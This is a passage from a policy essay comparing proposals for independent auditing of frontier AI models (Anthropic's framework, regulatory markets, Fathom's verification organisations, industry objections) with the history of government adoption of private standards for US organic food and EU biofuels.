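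Amodei wants frontier models regulated much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. A qualified third party would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could accelerate the other three. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

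Anthropic's framework, published with the essay, would cover developers that use more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Each would have to start regularly engaging at least one qualified independent evaluator within six months of the law's enactment. The evaluator would publish a review of the developer's latest risk report, including any disagreements with it, and could have no financial interest in the developer.

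Developers may look for lenient evaluators, so the framework suggests that agencies rate evaluators on their rigour and randomly assign the best ones, particularly when the stakes are high. Governments could also fund the evaluators or arrange a common industry fund, so that none depended on a single developer. However, random assignment and pooled funding are only options, and the core requirement leaves the developer to engage the evaluator. The framework is firmer that Congress should not displace state law with anything weaker than the framework, and that compliance should not give a developer a safe harbour from lawsuits.

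Anthropic was more tentative in March 2024. It expected third-party testing to become a legal requirement "ultimately", but thought it was not obvious which standards would be appropriate or effective. It wanted companies to do practice runs first and governments to mandate only a small set of tests. Anthropic argued that a test that was easy to run but measured safety badly would achieve nothing, while an accurate but expensive one would favour rich companies. Because regulations are hard to remove, it advocated a "minimal viable policy".

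The company's position had not shifted steadily in one direction, however. In 2023, Anthropic's *Charting a path to AI accountability* had already proposed requiring developers to have outsiders attack advanced systems to find their weaknesses, a practice called red teaming, before releasing them. It called for good red-teaming services to exist before the requirement took effect.

Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic seems to have changed its view of the danger more than its view of the auditors. Its 2026 framework still says that no mature system of independent evaluation exists. Amodei also warns, from experience with the Responsible Scaling Policy, that a fixed list of safety requirements can omit some of the largest risks, while requirements that turn out to matter very little may take up 95% of the compliance effort. A company can rewrite its policy to fix this, but a legislature may take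 years to amend a law. Anthropic's proposal therefore specifies whom the law covers, what evaluators may see and what penalties apply, but lets developers choose most of the tests and explain them in their own safety frameworks.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in such a law. It would have to obey the law itself, but, like the German carmakers, a developer that already tests its models and publishes the results would have less to change than one that does not. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) recounts that OpenAI also asked for federal rules, in a blueprint published on 2 June 2026. Companies that ask for a law may also expect its criteria to be easy to meet.

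## The views that criteria should stay out of statute

Anthropic's proposal lets developers choose most of the tests, partly because a legislature may take years to correct a bad list. Two other camps share that worry and would keep the criteria out of statute entirely. One wants governments to license private auditors, who would write the criteria. The other wants legislatures to wait until auditors and standards bodies have agreed on how to audit an AI system.

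### Regulatory markets

The best-known licensing proposal comes from the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic, who first described it in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). Their 2023 paper, *Regulatory Markets*, argues that legislators and agencies struggle to turn a goal such as safety into technical requirements (the "technical deficit"), so they leave the detail to private standards bodies, which don't answer to voters (the "democratic deficit").

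Private engineers could safely write the rules for steam boilers in the 1830s because everyone agreed that boilers shouldn't explode. AI standards often deal with questions that people disagree about. An ISO report on bias, for instance, offers statistical measures of unfairness, whereas judges and juries decide discrimination cases by weighing evidence and precedent. The standards are also expensive. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for the 14 AI standards that ISO had produced by the summer of 2022.

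Their solution is for government to decide what result it wants and for private regulators to work out how to achieve it. With self-driving cars, it would work as follows:

1. The government sets an outcome. This can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate, or a principle, such as maintaining public confidence in road safety.
2. It licenses several private regulators, each of which must first show that its methods can achieve the outcome.
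3. It requires every car company to buy regulation from one of them. The company chooses its regulator and can switch later. The regulator can impose requirements and collect fines, and it might, for example, demand data from the cars and use machine learning to detect risky driving.
4. The government tracks accidents and works out which regulators' clients have too many. It can then suspend those regulators' licences, attach conditions to them or revoke them.

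Unlike the auditors in Illinois, these private regulators write the criteria as well as check compliance with them. A regulator that found its test obsolete could replace it without waiting for a legislature. Hadfield and Clark also hope that selling regulation will attract investors and engineers who would never work for a government agency.

They add that a government could supervise five or ten private regulators more easily than 1,000 AI companies. This advantage disappears at the frontier, where developers may not outnumber private regulators.

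### Fathom's version

The Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* traces how the idea reached state legislatures. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, proposed a version he called "private governance" and compared to bank supervision. Fathom, a nonprofit that says it takes no money from corporations, turned this into model legislation. The private regulators in that legislation are the independent verification organisations (IVOs) that now appear in California's SB 813. A 2026 Connecticut law lets a state department approve up to five IVOs in a pilot.

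Fathom presents the IVO as a way to keep up with technology without trusting developers to judge themselves. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes an opt-in system for companies in which government sets the outcomes and competing expert bodies check whether AI systems achieve them. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Fathom author compares this check to crash-testing a product, rather than auditing whether a lab kept its word. A developer could satisfy an Illinois auditor by following an unambitious safety framework, yet still fail a test of the AI system itself.

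Because companies may decline to take part, Fathom needs incentives to attract them, and it points to customers' trust, legal clarity and access to insurance. The first version of SB 813, in 2025, offered far more legal protection than the text of August 2026. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, a certificate would have protected a company from claims for injury or property damage unless its misconduct was intentional.

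That version also weakened the first step of Hadfield and Clark's scheme. The state's Attorney General would have asked whether an applicant's plan ensured "acceptable mitigation of risk", but could not have changed the plan. Because that outcome is so vague, the private body would largely have decided how much risk was acceptable, which is the democratic deficit that regulatory markets were supposed to fix.

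Fathom's earlier proposal made certification voluntary for everyone. By June 2026, Fathom thought participation should be compulsory for catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks or loss of control over AI, a position close to Amodei's. It still preferred a voluntary system for ordinary harms to people and property. Fathom conceded that competition suits the voluntary tier better than the compulsory one, and it left open whether there should be a single IVO or many.

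### Measuring harms that rarely happen

Regulatory markets depend on the government noticing when a private regulator misses its required outcome. The government can do this for car accidents. Suppose it allows two crashes per million miles, and one regulator's clients drive 10 million miles a year. The limit for those clients is then 20 crashes a year. If they have 40, bad luck is a very unlikely explanation, and the government has good grounds to act within a year.

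Suppose the government wants no more than one AI catastrophe per 1,000 developer-years, and a regulator oversees five developers for ten years. If the regulator allows ten times that risk, each developer has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year. The chance of no catastrophe in all 50 developer-years is still 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%, compared with about 95% if the regulator meets the target. The government therefore learns very little about the regulator from a clean record, and the record stays clean until a catastrophe has happened.

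Hadfield and Clark's own example from frontier AI concerns models that might help somebody build a biological weapon, and it does not rely on counting disasters. The government would announce a date by which developers must hire a licensed red-teaming company. It would then appoint experts to judge companies applying for a license against a principle, roughly that their work must justify high confidence that a model can't help terrorists make dangerous toxins. The experts would decide what counts as high confidence and revisit the question as they learned more. Over time they might add more specific requirements or numerical measures.

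This is workable, but it gives up much of what made the outcome attractive. The experts would judge how good a regulator's tests look, as a standards committee does when it writes criteria, but they would work for the government and could change their minds without a new law. Regulatory markets were proposed because government lacked the technical knowledge that these experts would also need. Hadfield and Clark accept that their model reduces this problem without removing it.

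A government could also test the regulators directly. Hadfield and Clark suggest that for drones it might attack the systems a regulator had approved. It could do the same with AI models and learn something about the regulators without waiting for a catastrophe. However, there would be few frontier models to test, and a model that resists the government's attacks may still fail against better attacks.

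Fathom's *Behind the Scenes of an Independent Verification Organization (IVO)* describes a one-day role-playing exercise with Transluce, an AI research group, that tried out Fathom's process on easier cases, models that write insecure code or encourage self-harm. A tester can prompt a model thousands of times and count how often it does either, but can't measure loss of control this way.

### Keeping private regulators strict

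Hadfield and Clark argue that private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on how well they protect the public, since all of them would have to achieve the same outcome to keep their licences. This is their reply to the worry that developers will pick lenient regulators.

Whether this works depends on how likely the government is to catch a lenient regulator. Suppose leniency earns a regulator an extra $2 million a year, and losing its licence would cost it $20 million. Leniency stops being profitable once the yearly chance of losing the licence exceeds 10%. If only a catastrophe would reveal the problem, the chance of exposure is about 5% a year with the five developers above. The regulator expects to lose $1 million and gain $2 million, so it stays lenient. If the government instead tested models itself and had a 30% chance of exposing the regulator each year, the expected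 loss would rise to $6 million.

The threat to revoke a licence must also be believable. If there are only two licensed regulators, a government may hesitate to revoke one's licence because the other would then have a monopoly. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that competition will be hard to sustain where only two or three companies build a type of AI. They also warn that governments may neglect oversight. In their account, nobody in government formally oversaw the credit rating agencies before 2008, and the Federal Aviation Administration had far too little money to oversee Boeing properly before the 737 MAX crashes.

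The Senate committee raised the same concern about the first version of SB 813, warning that certifiers competing for business could start a "race to the bottom". It also noted that Fathom hoped to become one of the certifiers. The Institute for Law & AI proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead, so that insurers would lose money if they underestimated the risk. But insurers would have as little data on AI catastrophes as everyone else, and the largest losses might exceed what they could pay.

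Some private certifiers stay strict without close government supervision. The law professor Timothy Lytton studied two examples: Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which certifies products for fire safety, and the agencies that certify kosher food. His *Competitive Third-Party Regulation* argues that they succeeded where political opposition and small budgets had frustrated government regulators. He reports in an essay for The Regulatory Review that UL inspects factories at least four times a year, far more often than most government programmes, because each visit brings in a fee. New York and New Jersey, by contrast, cut their state kosher inspections drastically to save money. But Lytton doesn't think private certification always works. A private auditor rated the Peanut Corporation of America "superior" shortly before its products caused a salmonella outbreak that killed nine people.

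Lytton uses kosher food to explain what makes the difference. In the Cato Institute's *kosher certification model private regulation*, he argues that enough shoppers want reliable certification that a food company loses sales without it. Agencies therefore compete to be trusted, and have trained their inspectors in food chemistry as well as Jewish law. Food Safety News' *kosher certification a model for improving private food safety audits* (2013) adds two conditions. Observant shoppers look for mistakes, such as dairy ingredients in a product labelled dairy-free, and warn one another. The agencies also check each other's work, because an agency that certifies a biscuit depends on whoever certified the flavouring.

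AI meets these conditions only in part. An agency that certified a hospital's chatbot would depend on whoever certified the underlying model, so it would have a reason to check that certifier's work closely. Outside researchers who publicly break a certified model could act as the vigilant shoppers. But most customers can't tell whether a safeguard against biological weapons works, and many of the people a failure would harm are not customers. Kosher shoppers, by contrast, are themselves wronged by a careless certificate, so they have a personal reason to demand a better one.

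A kosher certificate is worthless if nobody trusts it, but companies would still buy an untrusted AI certificate if the law required one. Partnoy made a similar argument about credit ratings. Lytton's conditions therefore support Fathom's view that competition is better suited to the voluntary tier. They offer little reassurance about compulsory audits for catastrophic risk, where strictness would have to come mainly from the government's own checks.

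### The case for waiting

Industry associations have opposed California's audit bills, arguing that the field isn't ready. The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations, including TechNet, wrote a joint letter against AB 1405, the bill to register auditors. They called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent", as quoted by the California Assembly's privacy committee. They complained that the field lacked complete standard procedures, robust rules of professional conduct, and enough resources for such complicated work. They said auditors should have recognised credentials, keep trade secrets confidential and face legal consequences for misconduct.

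These are reasonable things to want from an auditor, but the committee drew the opposite conclusion from them. If the main obstacle is that nobody has decided who may conduct audits and by what standards, a law that starts to decide this seems like part of the solution.

The Chamber of Commerce also objected to the seven-member commission that SB 813, as then drafted, would have created to set standards for AI audits. It doubted that seven people could master the testing of AI in all the fields where companies use it, such as hospitals, banks and power grids. It pointed out that established standards bodies bring together thousands of specialists over many years. It also asked whether the commission would have to publish drafts, take public comments and defend its standards in court, as state agencies normally must. The committee suggested that the commission could use more staff and specialist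 working groups, and adopt standards through the usual rulemaking process.

Legislators instead removed the commission and the state-written standards on 24 August 2026. The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, welcomed the change in a letter the next day but still opposed the bill. It now complained that the bill set few objective qualifications for IVOs and gave the state no meaningful criteria for judging their methods. The two associations need not agree, but together their objections leave a legislature little room. They imply that the state lacks the expertise to write the standards, and that its approval may mean very little if it leaves them to auditors. The Alliance proposes building on international standards, such as those of ISO.

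TechNet's main argument is that state requirements could conflict. Ohio was considering its own IVO bill and Connecticut had its pilot, so a developer could face several technically incompatible sets of "best practices". This is a stronger argument for a common standard than for having none. Hadfield and Clark also have a partial answer, since several states could license the same private regulator while setting different targets. A developer could then deal with one regulator in all of those states, if the states trusted the same methods.

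The Alliance makes the most developed case for waiting. It thinks legislators should first decide which uses of AI need an outside audit, and then who may perform it. If the state approves auditors too early, it may favour immature methods that are hard to replace later. The Alliance also fears that voluntary audits will become compulsory in practice, because SB 813 lets courts consider them and companies may buy one to protect themselves. In the meantime, it would require companies to manage risks and write impact assessments for high-risk uses. These measures have the advantage of being familiar, but the companies would largely be assessing themselves.

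The Chamber of Progress, another technology association, registered opposition to the 2025 version of SB 813. In 2024, it and NetChoice had joined a coalition urging Newsom to veto SB 1047, a bill requiring safeguards for powerful models (Chamber of Progress, *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill*, 2024). The Chamber of Progress called that bill "heavy-handed", and Newsom vetoed it. Better audit standards might not win over some of the associations that oppose audit bills, because they have opposed other state AI safety rules as well.

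### Whether auditors will come if nobody has to hire them

One objection to waiting is that there may never be enough auditors until a law creates work for them. Few people will start a company, or spend years training for a profession, if a handful of developers can decide each year whether to hire anyone. Hadfield and Clark expect that under licensing, existing nonprofits would attract larger donations or become businesses that can raise capital. They point out that when governments required banks to run more tests and file more reports after the 2008 financial crisis, private firms quickly developed software to help banks comply. Anthropic's framework would also fund new evaluators directly.

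Demand can produce auditors without producing good ones, though. The firms that served the banks mostly automated rules that regulators had already written. AI auditors would have to invent reliable measures of danger, which CDT found notoriously difficult. If a law requires audits of ten developers by January and there are only enough competent people to audit three, the other seven will hire whoever is available. Those auditors will then have clients, revenue and a reason to defend their methods against better ones.

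A long lead time reduces this risk. Illinois gave developers and auditors about 18 months, and Hadfield and Clark would also announce the deadline well in advance. The government could also start with a few tests that work and add others as they improve. I think these measures answer the associations' worry about the shortage of auditors better than their worry about methods, because money and time reliably attract people but don't guarantee a scientific advance. Waiting has risks too, because developers will keep releasing more capable models in the meantime, and in most places they will decide for themselves who examines them.

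### Where the four views part

The first dispute is over whether criteria become less strict when a government adopts them. Critics of codification expect that they will, while supporters think wider coverage can make up for any loss. Under licensing, the law would set only the outcome. The industry associations worry more about premature or contradictory criteria than about lax ones. Organic food and biofuels are useful test cases because governments in both fields took over standards that private bodies had already written.

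People also disagree about whether auditors stay strict once the law recognises them. Critics think guaranteed customers make auditors careless, supporters of codification trust inspections and penalties to keep them strict, and regulatory markets rely on the threat of losing a licence. Similar arrangements have been used for decades with hospitals, rating agencies and company accounts.

The associations' case rests mainly on a third question, whether AI audit standards are good enough to put into law and whether anyone can keep them current. Amodei's proposal and regulatory markets could both go ahead without settled standards, but would then require more of the evaluators.

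Finally, every proposal depends on legislators. Regulatory markets need them to set a clear outcome and pay for oversight, and waiting to legislate makes sense only if they return to the subject once the field matures. SB 813 originally offered broad protection from lawsuits and later added a commission to write standards, but by the end of August 2026 it contained neither.

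## Whether criteria fell when governments adopted them: organic food and biofuels

In the 1990s, American farmers who wanted an organic certificate applied to a private certifier or a state programme, each with its own rules. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) has since replaced those rules with one national standard, although private certifiers still do much of the inspecting. For biofuels, the European Union instead wrote a short list of minimum criteria and recognised private schemes that met them, leaving the schemes free to require more. Critics say both governments weakened what they took over, and they are partly right in each case. The US standard lost strictness mainly in comparison with the strictest earlier rules, while the EU dropped whole subjects from the criteria.

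### The first draft of the US organic rule

Congress called for a national organic standard in the Organic Foods Production Act of 1990. Pittman, Mirus and colleagues write in *A Legal Guide to the National Organic Program* that the Act was meant to assure shoppers that organic food met a consistent standard and to make it easier to sell across state lines. Neither aim required stricter criteria than certifiers already used. The USDA Economic Research Service found that the existing state and private standards overlapped in many respects. But few certifiers had sought approval from an outside body, so shoppers had little assurance that a certifier applied its own rules properly.

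USDA published its first draft of the organic standards on 16 December 1997. Beyond Pesticides' *USDA Announces New National Organic Standards* recounts that this draft allowed genetically engineered crops, irradiation and the use of sewage sludge as fertiliser. USDA received 275,603 comments on it. A second draft, published in March 2000, drew another 40,774. USDA's *National Organic Program* (2000) explains that the second draft banned sludge in response to comments on the first. The final rule, issued on 21 December 2000, prohibits all three practices, according to a summary by USAID, the US foreign aid agency.

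The first draft supports the fear that a government will weaken a standard when it takes over, and the final rule shows that public pressure can reverse this. But the pressure was unusual because hundreds of thousands of people knew what sewage sludge was and didn't want it used to grow their vegetables. A proposal to shorten a laboratory test or accept a weaker statistical measure could lower a standard just as much, and hardly anyone would write in to object.

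The comments also changed less well-known parts of the rule. USDA added a requirement to conserve biodiversity to its definition of organic production after commenters noted that many private standards already had one. It also made some criteria more exact, for example by requiring farmers who compost in long rows to keep the material between 131°F and 170°F for 15 days and turn it at least five times. Beyond Pesticides reports that the rule also raised the minimum organic content of food labelled "made with organic ingredients" from 50% to 70%.

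The final rule was therefore much stricter than USDA's first draft. It is harder to say whether the rule was stricter than the private standards it replaced. The Economic Research Service says the rule eliminated the remaining differences between certifiers, so some probably had to raise their criteria while others had to lower them.

The rule changed who needed a certificate and who could issue one. From 21 October 2002, all but the smallest organic farmers and processors had to be certified, according to the USDA Economic Research Service. *The Long Awaited Organic Rule*, in Prepared Foods, reports a USDA estimate that the country had about 12,200 organic farmers at the time of the rule. The Economic Research Service's *U.S. Organic Farming in 2000-2001* counts 40 certifiers in 1997 and 53 in 2001. At least seven private certifiers had stopped certifying by the time the rule took full effect,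 though some may have stopped for reasons other than the rule.

Certifiers that stayed had to accept supervision. USDA's *Subpart F*, the part of the rule's preamble on accreditation, describes five-year approvals, with at least one randomly chosen site visit in each period. A certifier may not advise a farm on how to overcome a problem it has found there, and the person who inspects a farm may not also decide whether it passes. If USDA revokes a certifier's accreditation, the certifier can't return for at least three years. But USDA rejected requests that it always visit certifiers before approving them, arguing that a new certifier needs some clients before it can show that it works well.

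### The ban on stricter certifiers

Many people asked USDA to let private certifiers "raise the bar" by requiring more than the federal rule did. Some certifiers wanted to keep the right to refuse their seal to products that didn't meet their own standards. One commenter claimed that taking this right away would violate the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property without compensation.

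USDA refused to let certifiers require more in return for their seals, because it thought that differing criteria would defeat the Act's promise of a consistent national standard. It also made certifiers accept certificates issued by other accredited certifiers. USDA objected to certifiers claiming that the farms they certified were superior to other organic farms, though certifiers may publish facts that people can verify. A certifier may run a separate, stricter programme but can't call its criteria organic standards.

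For example, a certifier that used to require twice as much pasture per cow as the federal rule must now certify a dairy farm that meets only the federal rule, and must offer it the same seal as its other clients. In terms of club theory, the certifier can no longer exclude members who would dilute its reputation. This is the clearest case in organic food of a law lowering criteria, because the law deliberately eliminated stricter certification standards.

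However, the same ban prevents certifiers from using looser criteria to attract farms. Certifiers can still be lenient when they inspect farms or interpret the rule, but none can openly permit a pesticide the others forbid. Whether the trade-off was worthwhile depends on how many certifiers had stricter criteria than the federal rule in 2000 and how many had looser ones. The Economic Research Service found broad overlap, which suggests that most were fairly close to the federal level.

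USDA left two ways to make organic requirements stricter, and both need its approval. A state can propose stricter requirements of its own, and anyone can ask the National Organic Standards Board, an advisory body that Congress created, to recommend a change to the national rule. A certifier that once could have tightened its own standard at a board meeting now has to persuade the federal government to change the rule for all certifiers.

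Growers who farm in soil objected to organic certification for hydroponics, a method of growing plants in water and dissolved nutrients. In 2010, the National Organic Standards Board recommended excluding hydroponics from certification, but USDA did not adopt the recommendation. In 2017, a later board narrowly rejected a ban, and in 2022 a federal appeals court upheld USDA's decision to keep certifying hydroponic farms. Organic farmers who opposed certifying hydroponics founded the Real Organic Project, which offers an additional label to farms that hold the federal certificate, grow their crops in soil and raise their animals on pasture.

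The Real Organic Project shows that a stricter private standard can survive after the government takes over the original one. But its farmers have to pass two inspections and explain to shoppers why a product already labelled organic needs another label.

### Who controlled later revisions

Critics of codification expect an agency's criteria to drift towards what companies want. Parts of the organic rule did become less strict, though not always by USDA's choice.

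Arthur Harvey, a blueberry farmer in Maine, began the first major dispute by arguing that USDA's rule was weaker than the Act it implemented. In *Harvey v. Veneman* (2005), a federal appeals court agreed with him on several points. It found that the Act did not permit synthetic ingredients in processed food carrying the organic label, and that USDA's feed rules were too lenient for dairy cows on farms converting to organic methods. Later that year, Congress amended the Act to allow approved synthetic ingredients in processing and to let converting dairy farms feed their cows crops from land in its final year of conversion.

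Harvey's supporters could fairly say that Congress had lowered the legal standard, as the court had read it, to rescue the food industry from the ruling. But companies had already been using these ingredients under the 2000 rule, so the criteria they followed in practice stayed the same and shoppers would have noticed no change.

In 2013, USDA changed how it reviews the synthetic substances that organic producers may use as exceptions. Produce Grower reports that under the old policy, an exception expired after five years unless the 15-member board agreed to continue it. Under the new policy, an exception continues unless two-thirds of the board votes to end it. The Act already required a two-thirds majority for the board's decisions, so six opponents on a full board could end an exception before the change, while ten were needed afterward.

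USDA's change to the procedure may be the best example of the rule being quietly weakened. It made every substance on the list harder to remove, because a majority of nine to six against a substance would now leave it in place. The change itself added no substances to the list that year. Its effect on food depends on how often the board splits that way, and a substance that most members still consider necessary would have stayed on the list under either policy.

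Rules on animal welfare moved in both directions. USDA's *National Organic Program* recounts that the department published stricter requirements for organic livestock and poultry on 19 January 2017, the day before a new president took office, and withdrew them in March 2018, saying it had found three errors in its estimate of their costs and benefits. USDA issued a new version in November 2023. Farmers who had supported the first version waited almost seven years for this replacement. A private certifier that controlled its own standard could have adopted it immediately.

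The next reversal concerned mushrooms and pet food. USDA's *National Organic Program; Market Development for Mushrooms and Pet Food* (2024) set out what organic mushrooms may grow on, where their spawn (the material growers use to start a crop) may come from, and what organic pet food may contain. After the new administration froze pending regulations, USDA (2025) postponed the rule's effective date to 21 March 2025 but kept the March 2027 compliance deadline. In May 2025, USDA proposed rescinding the rule.

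The organic industry objected. The Organic Trade Association complained that USDA had not consulted the National Organic Standards Board. The National Organic Coalition argued in *Don't Roll Back the Rules* that certifiers already treated mushroom growers inconsistently, and that USDA had offered no new evidence, only a vague claim about reducing paperwork. USDA had not announced a decision by 1 April 2026. OMRI (2026), which reviews the materials organic farms use, said that it and the industry would prepare for the 2027 deadline anyway.

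Part of the rule lets pet food makers use certain nutrients and organic slaughter by-products whose status had been unclear, so the proposed repeal would not simply weaken the criteria. But repeal would leave certifiers free to keep interpreting the mushroom rules differently, and a grower could then look for the most lenient certifier.

The industry's reaction matters for the argument about capture. Companies that sell organic food charge more for it because shoppers trust the label, so they stand to lose if USDA makes the label vague. But some of them also profit from looser criteria, such as those that permit a synthetic ingredient or hydroponic growing. Which interest matters more to them seems to depend on the issue, so I would not expect the same companies to defend strict criteria every time.

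### Fraud and the 2023 enforcement rule

Most of these disputes were about what the label should require. USDA's 2023 rule, Strengthening Organic Enforcement, instead addressed weak enforcement, which had let people pass off ordinary grain as organic for years.

USDA (2023) describes how supply chains had outgrown the 2000 rule. Organic corn might pass through an uncertified trader, warehouse and broker before reaching a certified feed mill. In one Iowa case, a seller passed off at least $142 million of grain as organic over seven years. In South Dakota, the people behind another fraud set up new brokerages after USDA revoked their certificates. Brokers needed no certificate, so the department could not supervise them.

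USDA had already checked farms around the Black Sea more closely in 2018 and 2019, when it compared how much they sold with how much their land could have produced and investigated suspicious shipments. At least 180 operations there, 60% of the total, lost their certificates, although they had passed their certifiers' checks under criteria that were strict on paper. The region's share of US organic grain and oilseed imports, measured by value, fell from 49% in 2016 to 21% in 2018.

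The 2023 rule, which businesses had to follow from March 2024, extended certification to importers and to many brokers and traders. Every organic import now needs an electronic certificate. Inspectors must compare what a business bought or grew with what it sold, and certifiers must make unannounced visits to at least 5% of their clients each year. Congress had ordered several of these changes in 2018.

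The 5% requirement is modest. If a certifier picked farms at random, a farm that committed fraud for seven years would have about a 70% chance (0.95⁷) of never receiving a surprise visit. Certifiers can do better by choosing risky clients. Comparing purchases with sales probably does more to detect fraud than the surprise visits do, because it happens at every annual inspection.

USDA estimated that the rule would cost $14–19 million a year and bring benefits of $24–33 million. *USDA seeks to ease organic certification process, costs* (Hearden) reports that 37% of 188 certified organic farmers surveyed said keeping their certificates had become more difficult. They complained of redundant documents and higher fees, which fell hardest on small farms. The survey covered only farmers who were still certified, so it would have missed any who had already given up certification. USDA responded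 with a common application form, which is optional for certifiers.

For two decades, the federal rule combined fairly strict criteria with checks that a determined fraudster could evade. The government then strengthened the checks and extended them to more businesses, without changing what organic farms had to do. A voluntary scheme could also have improved inspections, but it could not have forced brokers to join or sent anyone to prison.

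### Europe's looser organic regulation

The EU adopted an organic regulation in 1991, partly because the organic movement asked for one. *Organic Agriculture*, a chapter of the book on private governance discussed earlier (Renckens 2020), describes the regulation as a public production standard with only modest rules for private schemes. In the early 2000s the European Commission, the EU's executive body, proposed severely limiting what those schemes could do. The schemes, the wider organic movement and important member states resisted, and the final changes in 2007 were milder. They made the EU's organic logo mandatory and required private auditors to be accredited.

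European private schemes therefore kept more room to set themselves apart than American certifiers did. The comparison suggests that a government can create a common legal minimum without forbidding stricter seals, and that USDA did not have to ban them. But having several seals fragments the market and makes it more confusing for shoppers and for companies that trade across borders, which USDA had wanted to avoid.

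### Biofuels: fewer criteria, far more fuel

Biofuels are transport fuels made mainly from crops such as maize, rapeseed, sugarcane and oil palm. European governments promoted them as a way to reduce greenhouse gas emissions, but by 2008 scientists and campaigners were linking them to deforestation and higher food prices.

The British government told fuel suppliers to blend biofuel into petrol and diesel. It encouraged them to use certified crops by publishing a list of principles and checking private certification schemes against it. Richardson (2014), in *The governance of primary commodities*, calls such a list a "meta-standard", a standard for judging other standards. He argues that Britain and the Netherlands used theirs to push private schemes to raise their criteria. Officials told schemes what they would need to change to qualify, and publicly named suppliers that used weak schemes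 or none. Richardson doesn't measure how far each scheme's criteria rose.

In April 2009 the EU passed its Renewable Energy Directive, which borrowed from the British list and left much of it out:

| | British scheme | EU directive of 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse gas saving compared with fossil fuel | 40% at first | 35% at first, rising to 50% by 2017 and 60% for newer plants |
| Forests, peat and other carbon-rich or biodiverse land | Covered | Covered |
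| Soil, water and air | Covered | No compulsory criteria |
| Workers' rights and land rights | Covered | No compulsory criteria |
| Result of failure | Bad publicity | Fuel does not count towards national targets or qualify for tax relief |

This is what Richardson means when he says the EU "levelled down" standards that national governments had raised. He is clearly right about the written standards, but suppliers could ignore the British ones. In the British scheme's second year, 63% of the biofuel sold in Britain met no sustainability standard, and suppliers couldn't trace 14% to a particular country. At most 37% of the fuel came with any of the protections in the middle column. The share may have been lower for some protections, because a private scheme could qualify without meeting all of the principles.

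The directive also left uncertified fuel legal, but it withdrew the public support that made biofuel worth selling. Suppliers had a strong reason to comply, since the market was worth about €8 billion and received around €3 billion in subsidies. The law plausibly raised the share of fuel certified for forest and peatland protection from a little over a third to nearly all. It guaranteed nothing on labour and land rights, where coverage depended on which private scheme a supplier chose. The result resembles the example of ten AI developers, in which a lower minimum still raised the average because so few companies had met the higher one.

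Ponte and Daugbjerg (2015), in *Biofuel Sustainability and the Formation of Transnational Hybrid Governance*, explain why the EU dropped the social criteria. The European Parliament's industry committee wanted criteria on workers' rights, land rights and food security. The Commission feared that these would break World Trade Organization (WTO) rules, which restrict how governments may treat imports that are physically the same but produced differently. In November 2008, Brazil and seven other biofuel producers warned that they might file a complaint. The Parliament's negotiators settled for a report on social issues every two years.

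So reluctant producers helped weaken this law, as the bargaining argument implies they would, but they were foreign exporters threatening a trade dispute rather than local firms lobbying their representatives. The threat may have been weaker than it looked. Richardson points out that trade associations for Argentine soy and Brazilian sugarcane had already helped found private schemes with social criteria, and Ponte and Daugbjerg doubt that exporting countries would want a public dispute about their labour conditions.

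### Competition between recognised schemes

The Commission recognised seven private schemes in July 2011 and six more in 2012. Two of the first seven, which industry had developed for the French and Spanish markets, had no social criteria. Producers anywhere could use these two schemes. Their certificates gave suppliers the same access to public support as certificates from more demanding schemes, which created nearly ideal conditions for forum shopping.

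One scheme, International Sustainability and Carbon Certification (ISCC), soon dominated the market. Ponte and Daugbjerg contrast it with the Roundtable on Sustainable Biomaterials (RSB), which gave campaigners and small producers a much larger say and attracted few customers. They found no sign yet that competition was making schemes stricter.

This evidence does not show that ISCC succeeded because it was lenient, although its success is often explained that way. Ponte and Daugbjerg compare the two schemes mainly by who helped run them and how quickly they moved, not by what each required of a farm. Suppliers may have chosen ISCC because it was fast, available and well connected; the German agriculture ministry had supported its development. WWF, which helped found several of the roundtable schemes, found that schemes with many kinds of members tended to have higher requirements, but an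 open membership does not necessarily make a scheme harder to pass.

ISEAL, an association of sustainability schemes, makes the stronger claim that the directive mainly helped "low-bar" schemes that companies had designed around the legal minimum. This is plausible, but RSB and two other recognised schemes are ISEAL members, so ISEAL was describing its own members' competitors. It also doesn't give market shares.

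Some stricter schemes grew because of the law. In 2011, twelve of Brazil's largest sugarcane mills obtained certificates from Bonsucro, a sugarcane roundtable with social criteria, essentially to sell into the EU. Ponte and Daugbjerg note that the directive-compliant versions of seven schemes include standards on matters such as land rights and working conditions. Unlike American organic certifiers, these schemes were allowed to demand more than the law required, and several did.

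The more damaging criticism is that the Commission failed to supervise how the schemes worked after recognising them, so it could not be sure that they applied the standards they had submitted. The European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, reported this in its special report 18/2016 and concluded that the certification system was not fully reliable. According to ISEAL's summary, the auditors also found recognised schemes that did not address forced labour, child labour or conflicts over land. The directive had never required schemes to address these issues, but the lack of supervision affected even the criteria it did contain.

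The EU later tightened the rules. In 2015 it limited how much fuel from food crops could count towards its targets. A revised directive in 2018 required new plants to achieve a greenhouse gas saving of 65%, required member states to supervise the bodies that audit biofuel producers, and began phasing out fuel from the crops most likely to cause deforestation elsewhere. The directive still made no general set of labour standards compulsory.

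### What would have happened without the laws

Neither case has a control group, and the closest substitute for organic food is the market before the federal rule. Retail sales grew by about 20% a year in the 1990s and reached $7.76 billion in 2000, according to the Organic Trade Association's estimate in Prepared Foods. USDA puts total organic sales in 2021 at more than $63 billion, which implies growth of roughly 10% a year since 2000. Certified farmland also grew by 74% between 1997 and 2001, before certification became compulsory.

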